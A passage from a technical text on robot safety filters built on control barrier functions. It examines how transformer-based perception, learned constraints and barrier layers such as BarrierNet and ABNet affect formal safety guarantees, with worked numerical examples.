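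## Letting a transformer supply the state, the obstacles or the safety rule

The proof for filtered proposals doesn't depend on the quality of the proposal, but it does depend on x and h. Suppose a transformer estimates the distance to the wall from a camera image, and the filter uses this estimate r instead of the true distance x. For every proposal, the filter's output is still in K(r), the set of actions that would be safe at distance r. But the plant is at distance x, so the action must be in K(x) to be safe. If r is greater than x, K(r) contains speeds that K(x) excludes, and the filter will pass them to the motors even if its code has no bugs.

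Let the reading always be 0.4 m too long, and let the planner keep asking for more speed than the filter allows. The robot then drives at

u = 0.5(r − 1) = 0.5(x + 0.4 − 1) = 0.5(x − 0.6).

It starts at x = 5, crosses the one-metre line after about 4.8 seconds and settles at x = 0.6. A log of h values calculated from the same reading cannot show the violation.

### A margin for bounded errors

If an engineer knows that the reading never exceeds the true distance by more than 0.4 m, the repair is one subtraction:

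u ≤ 0.5(r − 0.4 − 1).

Because r − 0.4 is at most x, the right side is at most 0.5(x − 1). The robot therefore satisfies the original condition at its true position, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof works without knowing the current error, and it only needs a bound on how much too long a reading can be, since a reading that is too short makes the robot slower.

The tightened condition makes the robot stop farther away than safety requires: at 1.4 m with an accurate reading, and at 1.8 m with a reading 0.4 m too short. At x = 1.2 m, an accurate reading produces a limit of −0.1 m/s, so the robot must back away from a position that is already safe. If its wheels cannot reverse, no available command meets the condition. The designer can replace negative limits with zero here, but only because standing still is always safe for this plant.

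An error bound that varies with the measurement wastes less space. Camera estimates often get worse with distance, so suppose that readings are at most 10% too long. The filter can then use r/1.1 instead of r − 0.4. If the reading is accurate, the robot now stops at 1.1 m instead of 1.4 m, and the bound still allows a 0.4 m error at 4 m.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalise this subtraction. Their controller receives a measurement y, such as an image, and a learned function turns it into an estimate x̂ whose distance from the true state is at most ε(y). Three terms of the barrier condition depend on the state: ∇h·f, ∇h·g and α(h). If their Lipschitz constants are L_f, L_g and L_α, then moving from x̂ to x can worsen the condition by at most ε(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖). The filter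 demands that much surplus at the estimated state:

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(y)(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

For the wall robot, ∇h·f is zero, ∇h·g is the constant −1, and α(h) changes by 0.5 per metre. The required surplus is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 m/s, and subtracting 0.4 m from the reading has the same effect. When the effect of the control depends on the machine's state, the surplus grows with ‖u‖, so uncertain perception restricts large commands most. The QP then becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex.

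The theorem also requires that each measurement determine the state uniquely and that an action with enough surplus exist. The first condition fails if two corridors look identical or mud covers the lens. Where the control influences h little compared with the error, the plant's drift alone must keep it safe. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable to keep the problem solvable, which gives up the hard guarantee, as with the soft constraints described earlier. They leave open whether the optimiser's output is Lipschitz, which the theorem requires. They tested the method on a simulated Segway.

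### Where the error bound comes from

The guarantee now depends on the 0.4 m figure, which someone has to justify for images the robot has not yet recorded.

A neural network verifier can prove that a network's output stays within a range for every input in a specified set. The guarantee is not statistical, but it covers only that set. An engineer can easily specify "every image whose pixels differ from this one by at most 2%", but it is much harder to specify "every photograph of a wall from five metres". A new poster on the wall may produce an image outside the set the proof covers.

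Dense testing can replace part of that proof under tightly controlled conditions. Suppose the lighting is fixed, so that the image depends only on x. An engineer measures the error every 10 cm and never finds more than 0.3 m. If the error can change by at most 2 m per metre travelled, it cannot exceed 0.4 m between test points. Every other condition that alters the image, such as the light or the colour of the wall, adds a dimension to the grid of tests.

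*Conformal prediction* needs only a sample of the images, not a description of them. The engineer records n calibration frames with known distances, computes how far each reading exceeds the true distance, and sorts these errors. For a failure rate δ, the bound is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 999 frames and δ = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest error. The error on a new frame then exceeds the bound with probability at most 1%, for any network and any error distribution.

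The result assumes that the new frame is *exchangeable* with the calibration frames, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption easily fails on a working robot. A different building changes the images, and even in the same building, a larger margin changes how the robot moves and so which images it records. Guaranteeing a low failure rate also takes a lot of data. The rank exceeds n unless n is at least 1/δ − 1, so a failure rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration frames. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the dependence between neighbouring frames. If the runs are exchangeable, the largest error in 99 runs bounds the error throughout a hundredth run with probability at least 99%.

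Redundant sensors help less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose the filter takes the smaller of a camera and a laser distance reading and subtracts 0.4 m. The guarantee then holds whenever at least one reading is within tolerance. If each sensor fails in one frame per thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together in one frame per million. But a glass wall can make both sensors fail at once, and if shared causes like this account for most failures, the joint failure rate may be close to the rate for a single sensor.

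Taking the smaller reading is especially useful when the laser has a trustworthy bound. The filter can compute its limit from the laser and allow the transformer only to lower that limit. The proof based on the laser then holds whatever the transformer outputs. The transformer may stop the robot unnecessarily, but it cannot make the robot hit the wall. If the plant can't safely stop, the transformer's restriction may conflict with the laser's, and the filter must ignore the transformer when that happens.

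### Verifying a controller against the worst error

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) analyze a finished controller to find the states from which bounded perception errors could make it fail. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes, for each point on a grid of states, the smallest safety margin the system would reach within a time horizon under the worst possible disturbances. The standard method assumes that the controller receives the true state. Lin and colleagues instead give the fixed controller an estimate, which is the true state plus an error. The error and the disturbance are then the only free inputs, and the margin is computed for the worst values of both.

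The method was tested on an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading from a wing-mounted camera, and a steering rule uses these estimates. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline. The error bounds came from running the network on simulated runway images and choosing limits that contained a given share of the observed errors. With limits covering up to 99.68% of the test errors, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds from its starting position on the centreline. With limits covering 99.7%, the proof failed for the original steering gains but succeeded for others.

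The proof shows that no sequence of errors within the limits can take the modelled aircraft off the runway in 20 seconds. The 99.68% is a measurement, and about one test frame in 310 fell outside the limits. At ten frames a second, a 20-second run would contain 200 frames, and the chance that at least one fell outside the limits could be as high as 64%. This isn't a crash rate, because the proof allows for the worst error within the limits at every instant, and one bad frame would rarely matter. But the proof gives no guarantee for a run with even one such frame.

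Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the worst-case calculation. In a second study, a rover steered around obstacles using uncertain position estimates, and Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 trajectories from each grid state with random errors. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the reachability method found. Random errors tend to cancel, but a camera's error on a dark surface may stay in the same direction for the whole approach.

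The worst-case calculation is limited by its grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as a shield's finite model does, and both studies used only three. Unlike a measurement-robust barrier function, the calculation doesn't require finding a suitable h first. Lin and colleagues point out that such a function may not exist when the error bound is large. They also describe barrier methods from 2025 that need no error bound fixed in advance, but finding a barrier and keeping its constraints feasible remain difficult.

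### When the bound can fail

Suppose the evidence supports a probabilistic contract: in each frame, the reading is more than 0.4 m too long with probability at most one in a million. The filter's contract assumes that this never happens. To combine the two, we need the probability that it happens at least once during a period of operation. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000 frames, so the union bound gives

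36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036.

The robot therefore stays safe for an hour with probability at least 96.4%. If the frames were independent, the failure probability would be almost the same, 3.5%. The bound on the failure probability rises to 29% over an eight-hour shift and reaches 100% after 28 hours, when it no longer guarantees anything.

A target of one failure in a million hours would require a per-frame failure rate of about 3 in 100 billion, which testing can't establish. By the rule that turned 1,000 clean runs into a limit of 0.3%, showing a rate of even one in a million takes three million independent frames without a failure, or 83 hours of video. Showing that the system meets the stricter target would take three million hours, which is over 340 years.

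Real failures usually come in bursts. If sunlight blinds the camera for ten seconds at a time, each burst spoils 100 frames, so the same average rate of bad frames produces a burst in only about 0.036% of hours. But each burst is more dangerous. With proposals capped at 3 m/s, the robot can travel at most 0.3 m during a single bad frame, which a slightly larger margin can absorb, but it could travel 30 m during a ten-second burst.

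The failure rate must also hold where the robot spends its time. Suppose the average rate is one in a million, but all the failures occur in the 1% of test frames taken within 1.5 m of the wall, where the wall fills the image. The rate near the wall is then one in ten thousand, and a robot that inspects the wall for an hour would receive 3.6 bad readings on average. Barrier filters make long periods near the wall likely, because they let a robot approach the boundary and then hold it there.

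### A transformer that imitates a Kalman filter

A transformer could also estimate the state from a history of noisy measurements. The classical method for this is the Kalman filter, a recursive formula that corrects a model's prediction with each new measurement. (It estimates a state and doesn't restrict actions, so it isn't a safety filter.) Goel and Bartlett (2024), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, answer their question for linear plants. The state follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + wₜ and the measurement is yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ, where w and v are disturbances. The Kalman filter's estimate is

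x̂ₜ = (A − LC)x̂ₜ₋₁ + Lyₜ₋₁,

with a fixed gain matrix L. Their transformer has a single softmax attention layer and works as follows.

1. It keeps the last H estimates and measurements as tokens.
2. For each stored pair it computes a candidate x̃ᵢ, the result of applying the Kalman formula to that pair.
3. It gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−β‖x̃ᵢ − x̃ₜ‖²), where x̃ₜ is the newest candidate and β is a constant.
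4. The weighted average of the candidates becomes the new estimate, which the next step uses in turn.

Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys and doesn't compute squared distances. Goel and Bartlett append the products of each token's entries to the token as extra features, so a query–key product can express the squared distance.

The error bound follows from the weights. A candidate at distance d from the newest one can shift the average by at most d·exp(−βd²). This is never more than 1/√(2eβ), where e ≈ 2.718, because distant candidates get tiny weights and close ones make little difference. One step therefore adds an error of at most H/√(2eβ). Later steps multiply old errors by A − LC, which is stable and shrinks them, so the total error stays bounded and can be made as small as desired by increasing β. In a one-dimensional example with A − LC = 0.5 and H = 10, staying within 1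 cm of the Kalman estimate at all times requires a β of about 740,000.

A further theorem covers the closed loop under the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which applies a fixed linear rule to the Kalman estimate to minimise an average quadratic cost. If the transformer replaces the Kalman filter, the plant's state stays within a chosen ε of its state under the original controller. Accurate estimates alone don't guarantee this, because each small error changes the action, the next state and all later measurements. The theorem could be used to preserve part of a safety margin. If the LQG controller keeps the plant 5 cm inside the safe set, a transformer version with ε = 1 cm keeps it at least 4 cm inside under the same disturbances.

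But the theorems compare the transformer with the Kalman filter, not with the true state. Under Gaussian noise the Kalman filter's error is unbounded, so the margin for a safety filter would still be probabilistic. Attention also plays a modest role, since with H = 1 the construction is exactly the Kalman filter, and a longer history only adds old candidates that a large β must suppress. The result shows that softmax does not prevent a transformer from filtering accurately, but it is not evidence that a long context helps.

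Goel and Bartlett constructed the network in these theorems by calculating its weights from A, C and L. An engineer who knows those matrices can run the Kalman filter directly in a few lines of code. Training a transformer on data gives different weights, and the existence of good weights doesn't imply that training finds them. Goel and Bartlett leave learning and generalisation to future work. The theorems also require measurements that are linear in the state, so they don't cover camera images.

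### Reading the target from a VLA's attention

A missed obstacle is harder to correct for than an inaccurate distance. If the network fails to detect a person, the filter has no constraint for that person, and a larger margin around the detected objects doesn't help. A manipulation robot has to touch one object while avoiding the others, so the system must also identify which constraint the filter should leave out. AEGIS identifies its obstacle only at the start of an episode, while KNOWS, which Park, Zhang and colleagues built to track moving obstacles, identifies the target at every step from the VLA's attention.

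1. A segmentation model finds the movable objects, and software fits an ellipsoid around each. The ellipsoids keep their shapes, but their positions change with every new image.
2. The software recomputes a single attention head of the π0.5 policy, which indicates how strongly the tokens that produce the action attend to each patch of the image. This takes 0.8 milliseconds.
3. It adds up the attention that falls on each object over recent frames and divides by the object's visible area, so that large objects don't win through size alone.
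4. If one object leads clearly, the filter treats it as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If no object does, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

Park, Zhang and colleagues found the head by recording every head during four episodes and choosing the one that attended most to the correct object. They used it in all their tests. The table averages their results over the four task suites of SafeLIBERO. "Fixed obstacle" is their comparison filter from the previous section, which has the obstacle's true outline but never updates it.

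| Outcome | No filter | Fixed obstacle | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacles | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Safe and successful, stationary obstacles | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Safe and successful, moving obstacles | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

The "43%" improvement in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the last two collision rates for moving obstacles. Most of it may have nothing to do with attention, because KNOWS both updates the positions and reads the target from the VLA, while the fixed-obstacle filter does neither. The main comparison doesn't include a filter that tracks every object but takes its target from a fixed label, which would separate the two effects. With stationary obstacles, where tracking matters less, KNOWS collided somewhat more often than the filter with exact information.

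The geometry is the best-supported part of this system. For a direction n, the function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids along n. Park, Zhang and colleagues call it a practical margin rather than a formal certificate, because it merges two conditions from the method they adapted. Yet whenever h is positive, a plane perpendicular to n fits between the ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. The rest of the safety argument has gaps. The filter uses a linear approximation of h, so one step may reduce the margin by more than the constraint allows. A separate controller then moves the arm with a tracking error that nobody has bounded. The accuracy of the segmentation and the attention head is known only from tests. When the attention signal is unclear, the system adds a constraint, but a confident wrong choice removes the constraint on an object that the robot should avoid.

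The same head may be useful as a warning signal. Across 80 episodes of long tasks, a random successful episode had higher early attention on the correct object than a random failed one 93% of the time. A system could slow down or ask for help when this attention is low. It would still need a separate safety argument, because a correlation with task success doesn't limit how large an error can be.

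### Turning instructions into constraints

A transformer can also supply h itself. If a user tells a delivery robot to keep away from the swimming pool, the filter needs a constraint that no engineer wrote in advance. Two recent systems handle such instructions very differently.

In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to translate the instruction into a short, human-readable form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning rate. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" becomes an exclusion constraint with the object "car" and a buffer of 0.25. A perception module then finds the object in the camera images and marks its position on a map. Software uses the map to compute h, the distance to the object minus the buffer. A filter then simulates sampled sequences of future commands and intervenes when the proposed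 command would leave too small a margin.

Feng and colleagues tested the translation by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, twelve instructions five times each. It produced the correct form in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. It never produced a wrong form, which is the more important result for safety. But twelve distinct instructions are too few to rule out that the model misreads about a fifth of all instructions. In simulation, with perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors, the robot obeyed the instruction throughout in 93–100% of runs, depending on the type of constraint. A physical robot in a cluttered office also obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk.

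No step in this chain has a proof. Feng and colleagues state that their filter does not formally guarantee continued safety, because it looks only a short time ahead and samples the possible commands. The filter would be the easiest step to strengthen, since a verified barrier filter could enforce the instruction once it has become an explicit distance constraint. The proof would then establish that the robot obeys the constraint, but tests would still have to show that the constraint matches the instruction and that the map matches the room. Neither the proof nor these tests would show whether the instruction captures what the user wants.

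In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) feed the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction into the vision-language part of π0.5 and average its output into one vector, which they use instead of the readable form. A learned *critic* uses this vector to estimate the worst future safety margin after a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples other actions and, from those the critic rates as safe, takes the one nearest to the proposal.

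In a task where the robot had to move a block without hitting a named object, this filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, the collision rate in the first task was still 46%, so much of the error must come from the learned critic and the actions it selects rather than from poor vision.

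The filter does respond to the instruction. When the controller drove the robot towards an object, the robot touched it in 26% of runs if the instruction named that object and in 74% if it didn't. With objects absent from the filter's training, the rates were 52% and 60%, so the instruction made little difference. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction. The only evidence that it will comes from experiments, and no one can inspect the rule before the robot follows it, because the rule exists only as part of a vector.

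Both systems need a way to decide what counts as a violation, and one option is to ask a vision-language model. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven models on 250 images that showed a violation and 250 that didn't. The most accurate, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations and correctly labelled 95.2% of the other images as safe. Several models labelled almost every image as safe, so they scored about 50% accuracy while missing nearly all the violations. Newer models may do better, but a filter that relied on one would still miss any violation the model missed.

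Changing a constraint during operation can also break the safe-start hypothesis. Suppose the wall robot is at 1.5 m when a user asks it to stay two metres away. With h = x − 2, the margin is −0.5 and the filter requires the robot to back away at 0.25 m/s or faster. The robot approaches the new safe set, but the theorem doesn't apply until the robot is inside. Another constraint may also make the retreat impossible.

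### Verdicts that arrive late

A model's output describes the scene at the moment the camera took the image. If a vision-language model takes two seconds per image and starts on a new one as soon as it finishes, each output is two seconds old when it arrives and four seconds old when the next one replaces it. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m in four seconds. A filter that relied on the model to detect people would therefore need a margin of 6 m plus the distance the robot travels. This is too much for most rooms, so a fast detector has to find people, and the slow model can only identify things that rarely change.

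For the stationary wall, the filter can correct an old reading by subtracting the distance the robot has driven since the image was taken. For anything that moves on its own, the error bound must grow with the reading's age. The bound also grows with time in the rover study by Lin and colleagues, where a rover estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis. Switching on the headlights resets the bound to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover could drive in the dark from each state before the worst possible error might lead to a collision. Their policy switches the lights on just before that time runs out, and the safety guarantee holds if the assumed growth rate is correct.

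The same approach works for a slow model's answers. The system should record when the camera took each image, not when the answer arrived, and compute how long the answer can support a safe action. After that time, an answer that the path is clear expires, and the filter treats the path as blocked until a new "clear" answer arrives. An answer that someone is in the way should stay in force until a fresh image contradicts it. With these rules, the robot stops if the model crashes or loses its connection, whereas a filter that kept the last answer could go on treating the path as clear.

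## Training a safe output layer together with the network

A network trained without a safety filter may propose actions that the filter will not accept. In the quadrotor test by Yun and colleagues, the policy followed its path better when it had trained with the filter. An engineer can go further and make the filter a layer of the network. Training then adapts the earlier layers to the filter and can also tune the filter, as long as it does not change the parts on which the safety proof depends.

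### The quadratic program as the last layer

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, made the CBF quadratic program the last layer of a neural network. The earlier layers, which could be a transformer, read an observation z, such as an image or a list of sensor readings. From z they compute a matrix H, a vector F and a positive number c. The last layer then outputs the action u that minimises

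½uᵀHu + Fᵀu  subject to  ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −c α(h(x)).

Without the constraint, the layer would output −H⁻¹F, so this vector is the network's proposal. H sets how strongly the layer penalises deviation from the proposal in each direction, and c is a caution parameter. For the wall robot with proposal p, the layer minimises (u − p)² subject to u ≤ c(x − 1). When x = 5, setting c = 0.5 gives the familiar limit of 2 m/s, c = 0.25 lowers it to 1 m/s, and c = 1 raises it to 4 m/s. A network could learn a low c for a glass wall and a high c for a padded one.

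Xiao and colleagues call this constraint soft, but it has no slack variable. Every output satisfies the barrier condition exactly for the current value of c.

Training requires the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to H, F and c. For the wall robot, the output is the smaller of p and c(x − 1). Suppose c = 0.5 and the network proposes 3 m/s at x = 5, where a demonstrator drove at 1.2 m/s. The layer outputs 2 m/s, which is 0.8 m/s too fast. A small change in p doesn't change this output, so a filter with a fixed c would provide no training signal here. But the output changes by 4 m/s per unit of c, so training can lower c towards 0.3, where the limit is 1.2 m/s.

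In general, the solution of a QP satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations in which the active constraints balance the gradient of the objective. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system, and solving it once gives the gradient of the training loss with respect to H, F and c. Backpropagation then carries this gradient into the earlier layers. An error in this calculation would make training worse but could not make the output unsafe, because the layer solves the constrained problem every time it runs.

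### What training may change

The proof for an ordinary filter holds for every proposal, so H and F can take any values as long as H is positive definite, which ensures a single best action. The caution parameter needs a short additional argument. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is ḣ ≥ −c(t)h, and the comparison argument gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds).

The right side is never negative as long as c stays bounded, however c varies. The lower bound at the end of a run depends only on the average of c, so a c that averages 0.5 gives the same bound as a constant 0.5.

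The network must not control x, f, g or h. If it could move the line from x = 1 to x = 0.5, every output would still satisfy the barrier condition for the new line, but the robot could stop half a metre from the wall. The QP therefore has to get the robot's state from a source with its own error bound. It also has to be the last layer, because a learned layer after it could change the action.

A digital controller also needs an upper limit on c. The earlier condition γΔt ≤ 1 applies to c, so a robot that updates its command every 0.1 seconds needs c ≤ 10. Suppose training pushes c to 15. At 1.2 m from the wall, the speed limit is 3 m/s, and a robot that holds this speed for 0.1 seconds ends up at 0.9 m. The engineer can prevent this by computing c as ten times a sigmoid, a smooth function whose values lie between zero and one. Xiao and colleagues recommend sigmoids for a different reason,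 which is that their theorem requires the caution parameters to be Lipschitz. They list violations between time steps as a limitation of the method.

The QP must also have a solution. BarrierNet includes actuator limits, but its theorem assumes that some action within them satisfies the barrier condition. If c is low, the condition can require harder braking than the brakes can deliver. The backup-based function h = x − 1 − v²/2 avoids this problem because full braking keeps h constant, which satisfies the condition for every positive c.

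The simulations show both the benefit of the layer and the time-step problem. In a traffic-merging task, each car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. When BarrierNet learned from an optimal controller that drove exactly at this limit, its cars sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds. When it learned from a more cautious controller, all ten trained copies kept the gap, while networks without the layer didn't keep it reliably. In a navigation task, Xiao and colleagues trained the networks with an obstacle of 6 m radius and then tested them with a larger one. BarrierNet avoided it because the radius enters its constraint directly, while the network without the layer collided. A barrier layer with fixed parameters also avoided the collision but strayed farther from the demonstrated path.

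Differentiating through an optimiser is expensive. According to Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, earlier methods typically handled at most 16 state dimensions, and they use operator splitting, which breaks an optimisation into simpler steps, to go beyond this. Wang et al. (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-Form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, replace the optimiser with a formula. The log-sum-exp function can merge several margins into one smooth value slightly below the smallest:

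h̃ = −(1/β) ln(Σ exp(−βhᵢ)).

With β = 10, two margins of 0.4 m merge into one of 0.33 m. A single constraint has the closed-form projection given earlier, so the layer needs no solver. The engineer must still check that h̃ is a valid barrier function, because midway between two obstacles the gradients of the two margins can cancel, and then no command changes h̃.

### Averaging safe actions

One BarrierNet layer produces one action from one view of the scene. Xiao, Wang and Rus (2024), in *ABNet*, run several such layers, or heads, side by side. In a driving model, one head might see the left lane boundary and another the right. Head k outputs an action uₖ, and the network applies the weighted sum

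u = Σwₖuₖ, with every wₖ ≥ 0 and Σwₖ = 1.

The safety theorem holds because the barrier condition is linear in the action at each state. For a constraint of relative degree one, the argument takes three steps.

1. Each head solves its own QP, so ∇h·f + (∇h·g)uₖ + cₖα(h) ≥ 0.
2. Multiplying this by wₖ preserves the direction of the inequality, because wₖ is not negative.
3. Add the results over all heads. The weights sum to one, so ∇h·f appears exactly once, and the second terms add up to (∇h·g)u.

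The sum is the barrier condition for the combined action, with the weighted average Σwₖcₖ as its caution parameter. The rest of the invariance proof is unchanged. If there are several constraints, the same argument applies to each.

Suppose the wall robot is at x = 5, where c = 0.5 allows 2 m/s. Heads that propose 2 and 1 m/s with weights 0.7 and 0.3 give 1.7 m/s, which is within the limit. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 also sum to one, but they give 2.5 m/s and break the limit, although both heads proposed safe speeds. Non-negative weights can also break the limit if they sum to more than one, as 0.9 and 0.6 do, giving 2.4 m/s. A sum below one is harmless at x = 5, but if a disturbance has pushed the robot to x = 0.8, it must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Two heads that each propose backing away at 0.1 m/s, with weights that sum to 0.7, give only 0.07 m/s.

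The average must also be an action that the machine can perform. If the motors can only stop or run at 0.2 m/s and above, they can't run at 0.1 m/s, the average of 0 and 0.2 m/s. The theorem therefore needs a convex set of actions, which is a set that contains every average of its members. Lower and upper limits on each motor give such a set, but a choice between an open and a closed gripper doesn't.

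A robot that averages the velocities from two heads avoids the obstacle even when one head passes on the left and the other on the right. If one head outputs 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s left, and the other outputs 2 m/s forward and 1 m/s right, equal weights send the robot straight ahead. Both heads must reduce their forward speed as the robot approaches, so it stops in front of the obstacle and gets stuck. Averaging planned positions is unsafe, because the midpoint between a waypoint on the left and one on the right may lie inside the obstacle. Averaging actions can also violate a condition on the next state when time steps are large, because h at the next state is usually not linear in the action.

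The "attention" in ABNet's name refers to heads that focus on different parts of the observation. The weights used to average the heads' outputs are either trained numbers or computed from each head's error on test data. The networks in the experiments have fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. But the safety argument uses only the weights' current values, so the weights could also depend on the input, as they do in softmax attention. The vectors being averaged would have to be safe actions, not the internal value vectors of an ordinary attention layer.

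### Why the heads must share lower-order terms

When the motors control acceleration, the proof needs a chain of functions, each with its own caution parameter. For the wall robot, ψ₁ = c₁(x − 1) − v must stay non-negative, and the constraint on the acceleration a is

a ≤ c₁c₂(x − 1) − (c₁ + c₂)v.

ABNet's heads can each have their own c₂, but they must share c₁ so that every head keeps the same ψ₁ non-negative and averaging works as before. If c₁ differs between heads, each head keeps a different function non-negative, and the average is not guaranteed to keep any of those functions non-negative.

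Suppose one head has c₁ = c₂ = 0.1 and another has c₁ = c₂ = 1. Starting from rest at x = 5, either head alone would always keep the robot behind the one-metre line. With equal weights, the average of their limits is a = 0.505(x − 1) − 1.1v. A robot whose acceleration always equals this average crosses the line after 5.5 seconds and comes as close as 0.91 m to the wall. The first head's proof covers speeds of at most 0.4 m/s at the start and less nearer the wall, but the second head brings the robot up to 1.2 m/s. If both heads use c₁ = 0.1 and keep their different values of c₂, the robot never crosses the line.

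A single head can cause the same problem by changing c₁ during the run. Suppose the robot is at x = 5 and moving at 4 m/s, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5. The constraint requires braking of at least 4 m/s². If the network lowers c₁ to 0.25, which ought to make the robot more careful, the formula requires only 2.5 m/s². A robot that brakes no harder than required then crosses the line after 1.6 seconds. The formula omits the term in the full derivative of ψ₁ for the rate of change of c₁, which would require harder braking while c₁ falls.

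In BarrierNet's navigation tests, Xiao and colleagues set this derivative term to zero because their controller works in discrete time steps. ABNet likewise treats z as constant within each step. The proof then holds within each step, but it doesn't rule out ψ₁ becoming negative when c₁ changes at the next one. The simplest remedy is to train the lower-order parameters as constants and let only the last one, whose derivative isn't needed, depend on the observation.

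Xiao and colleagues' second theorem states that merging two ABNets with non-negative weights that sum to one preserves safety. The merged model is itself an ABNet, because a weighted average of weighted averages is still a weighted average. Each of its head weights is the old head weight multiplied by that model's merging weight. The theorem doesn't explicitly require the two models to share their lower-order terms, but the proof depends on it, as the example with two heads shows. For heads trained separately, Xiao and colleagues choose one head's lower-order parameters, or average them across heads, before combining the heads. This can change how the heads behave, but each QP enforces the new constraint.

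Averaging the outputs of models that enforce different constraints also doesn't guarantee that the result satisfies all of them. Suppose one model's quadratic program (QP) contains only the constraint for a wall, and another's contains only the constraint for a moving cart. If the wall limits speed to 2 m/s, the first model could propose 2 m/s and the second 4 m/s, and their equal-weight average of 3 m/s would exceed the limit. A head may take only part of the scene as input, but its QP must contain every constraint.

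### What the experiments measured

In the 2024 preprint, Xiao and colleagues tested ABNet on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each model per task. In the first, a vehicle steers around a circular obstacle after training on 100 demonstrations. In the second, a two-link arm reaches past an obstacle. For both tasks, they added random noise of up to 10% to the network's input. In the third, a car drives past parked cars using camera images from VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data. They repeated the driving test with 50% image noise. The margins in the table are the lowest values of h in any run.

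| Model | Lowest margin, vehicle | Lowest margin, arm | Driving: crashes | Driving: obstacles passed | Crashes with 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | −14.140 | −11.027 | 6% | 94% | 31% |
| Barrier layer, fixed parameters | 36.659 | 2.905 | 4% | 39% | 1% |
| BarrierNet | 5.045 | 0.147 | 3% | 33% | 23% |
| ABNet, ten heads | 12.639 | 0.039 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The margins are values of h, not distances. In the vehicle test, h is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. If the radius were 6 m, as in the earlier BarrierNet test, the unconstrained network would have gone 1.3 m into the obstacle, while BarrierNet would have kept 0.4 m away and ABNet 1.0 m. Any positive value satisfies the specification, so ABNet's larger margin doesn't make its guarantee stronger. A large average margin is also a drawback in the paper's evaluation, because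 it means a longer detour. By lowest margin alone, the fixed layer would rank first in the first two tests, and BarrierNet kept a larger margin than ABNet in the arm test.

ABNet's advantage is clearest in the driving test. With 100 runs each, the difference between three crashes and none could be chance, but the gaps in obstacles passed and in crashes under heavy noise are far too large for that. BarrierNet usually learned to brake in front of the parked car, while ABNet learned to steer around it.

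BarrierNet and the fixed layer crashed even though both have a safety theorem. The problem is worse than the crashes alone show, since BarrierNet's lowest margin in the noise-free driving test averaged −4.882 over the runs. Xiao and colleagues blame badly learned caution parameters, which make violations between time steps worse. In the noisy test, the layer with fixed parameters crashed in only 1% of runs, which fits this explanation. A cap on c, chosen for the time step, would address the cause directly. Averaging ten heads may have helped by reducing the effect of extreme values of c, but ABNet's theorem doesn't cover the time between steps either.

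Averaging also made the commands steadier. In the vehicle test, the spread of the steering command across runs fell from 0.074 with BarrierNet to 0.049 with ten heads and stayed there with 100. If the heads' errors had been independent, the spread would have fallen to about 0.023 with ten heads and 0.007 with 100, but the heads all received the same noisy input and so shared much of the error. The theorem covers any amount of noise in the proposals and weights, but the constraints must use the exact state. Xiao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for a known model and specification.

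These numbers describe the preprint's version, in which each head solves a QP. The version published at the ICML machine-learning conference, *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changes the name from "Attention BarrierNet" to "Adaptive explicit-Barrier Net" and builds the barriers into a closed-form model, without a differentiable optimiser. It claims the same kind of guarantee and covers the same three tasks, but the preprint's margins are not results for the new model.

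### Transformers trained with barrier-like critics

Two systems use transformers and train with the barrier condition, but neither has a verified constraint in its output layer. In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) started with a transformer that imitates demonstrations by predicting the next action from past observations and actions. They then froze it and trained two critics on its internal vectors. One critic scores the current state, and the other scores the state that a proposed action would lead to.

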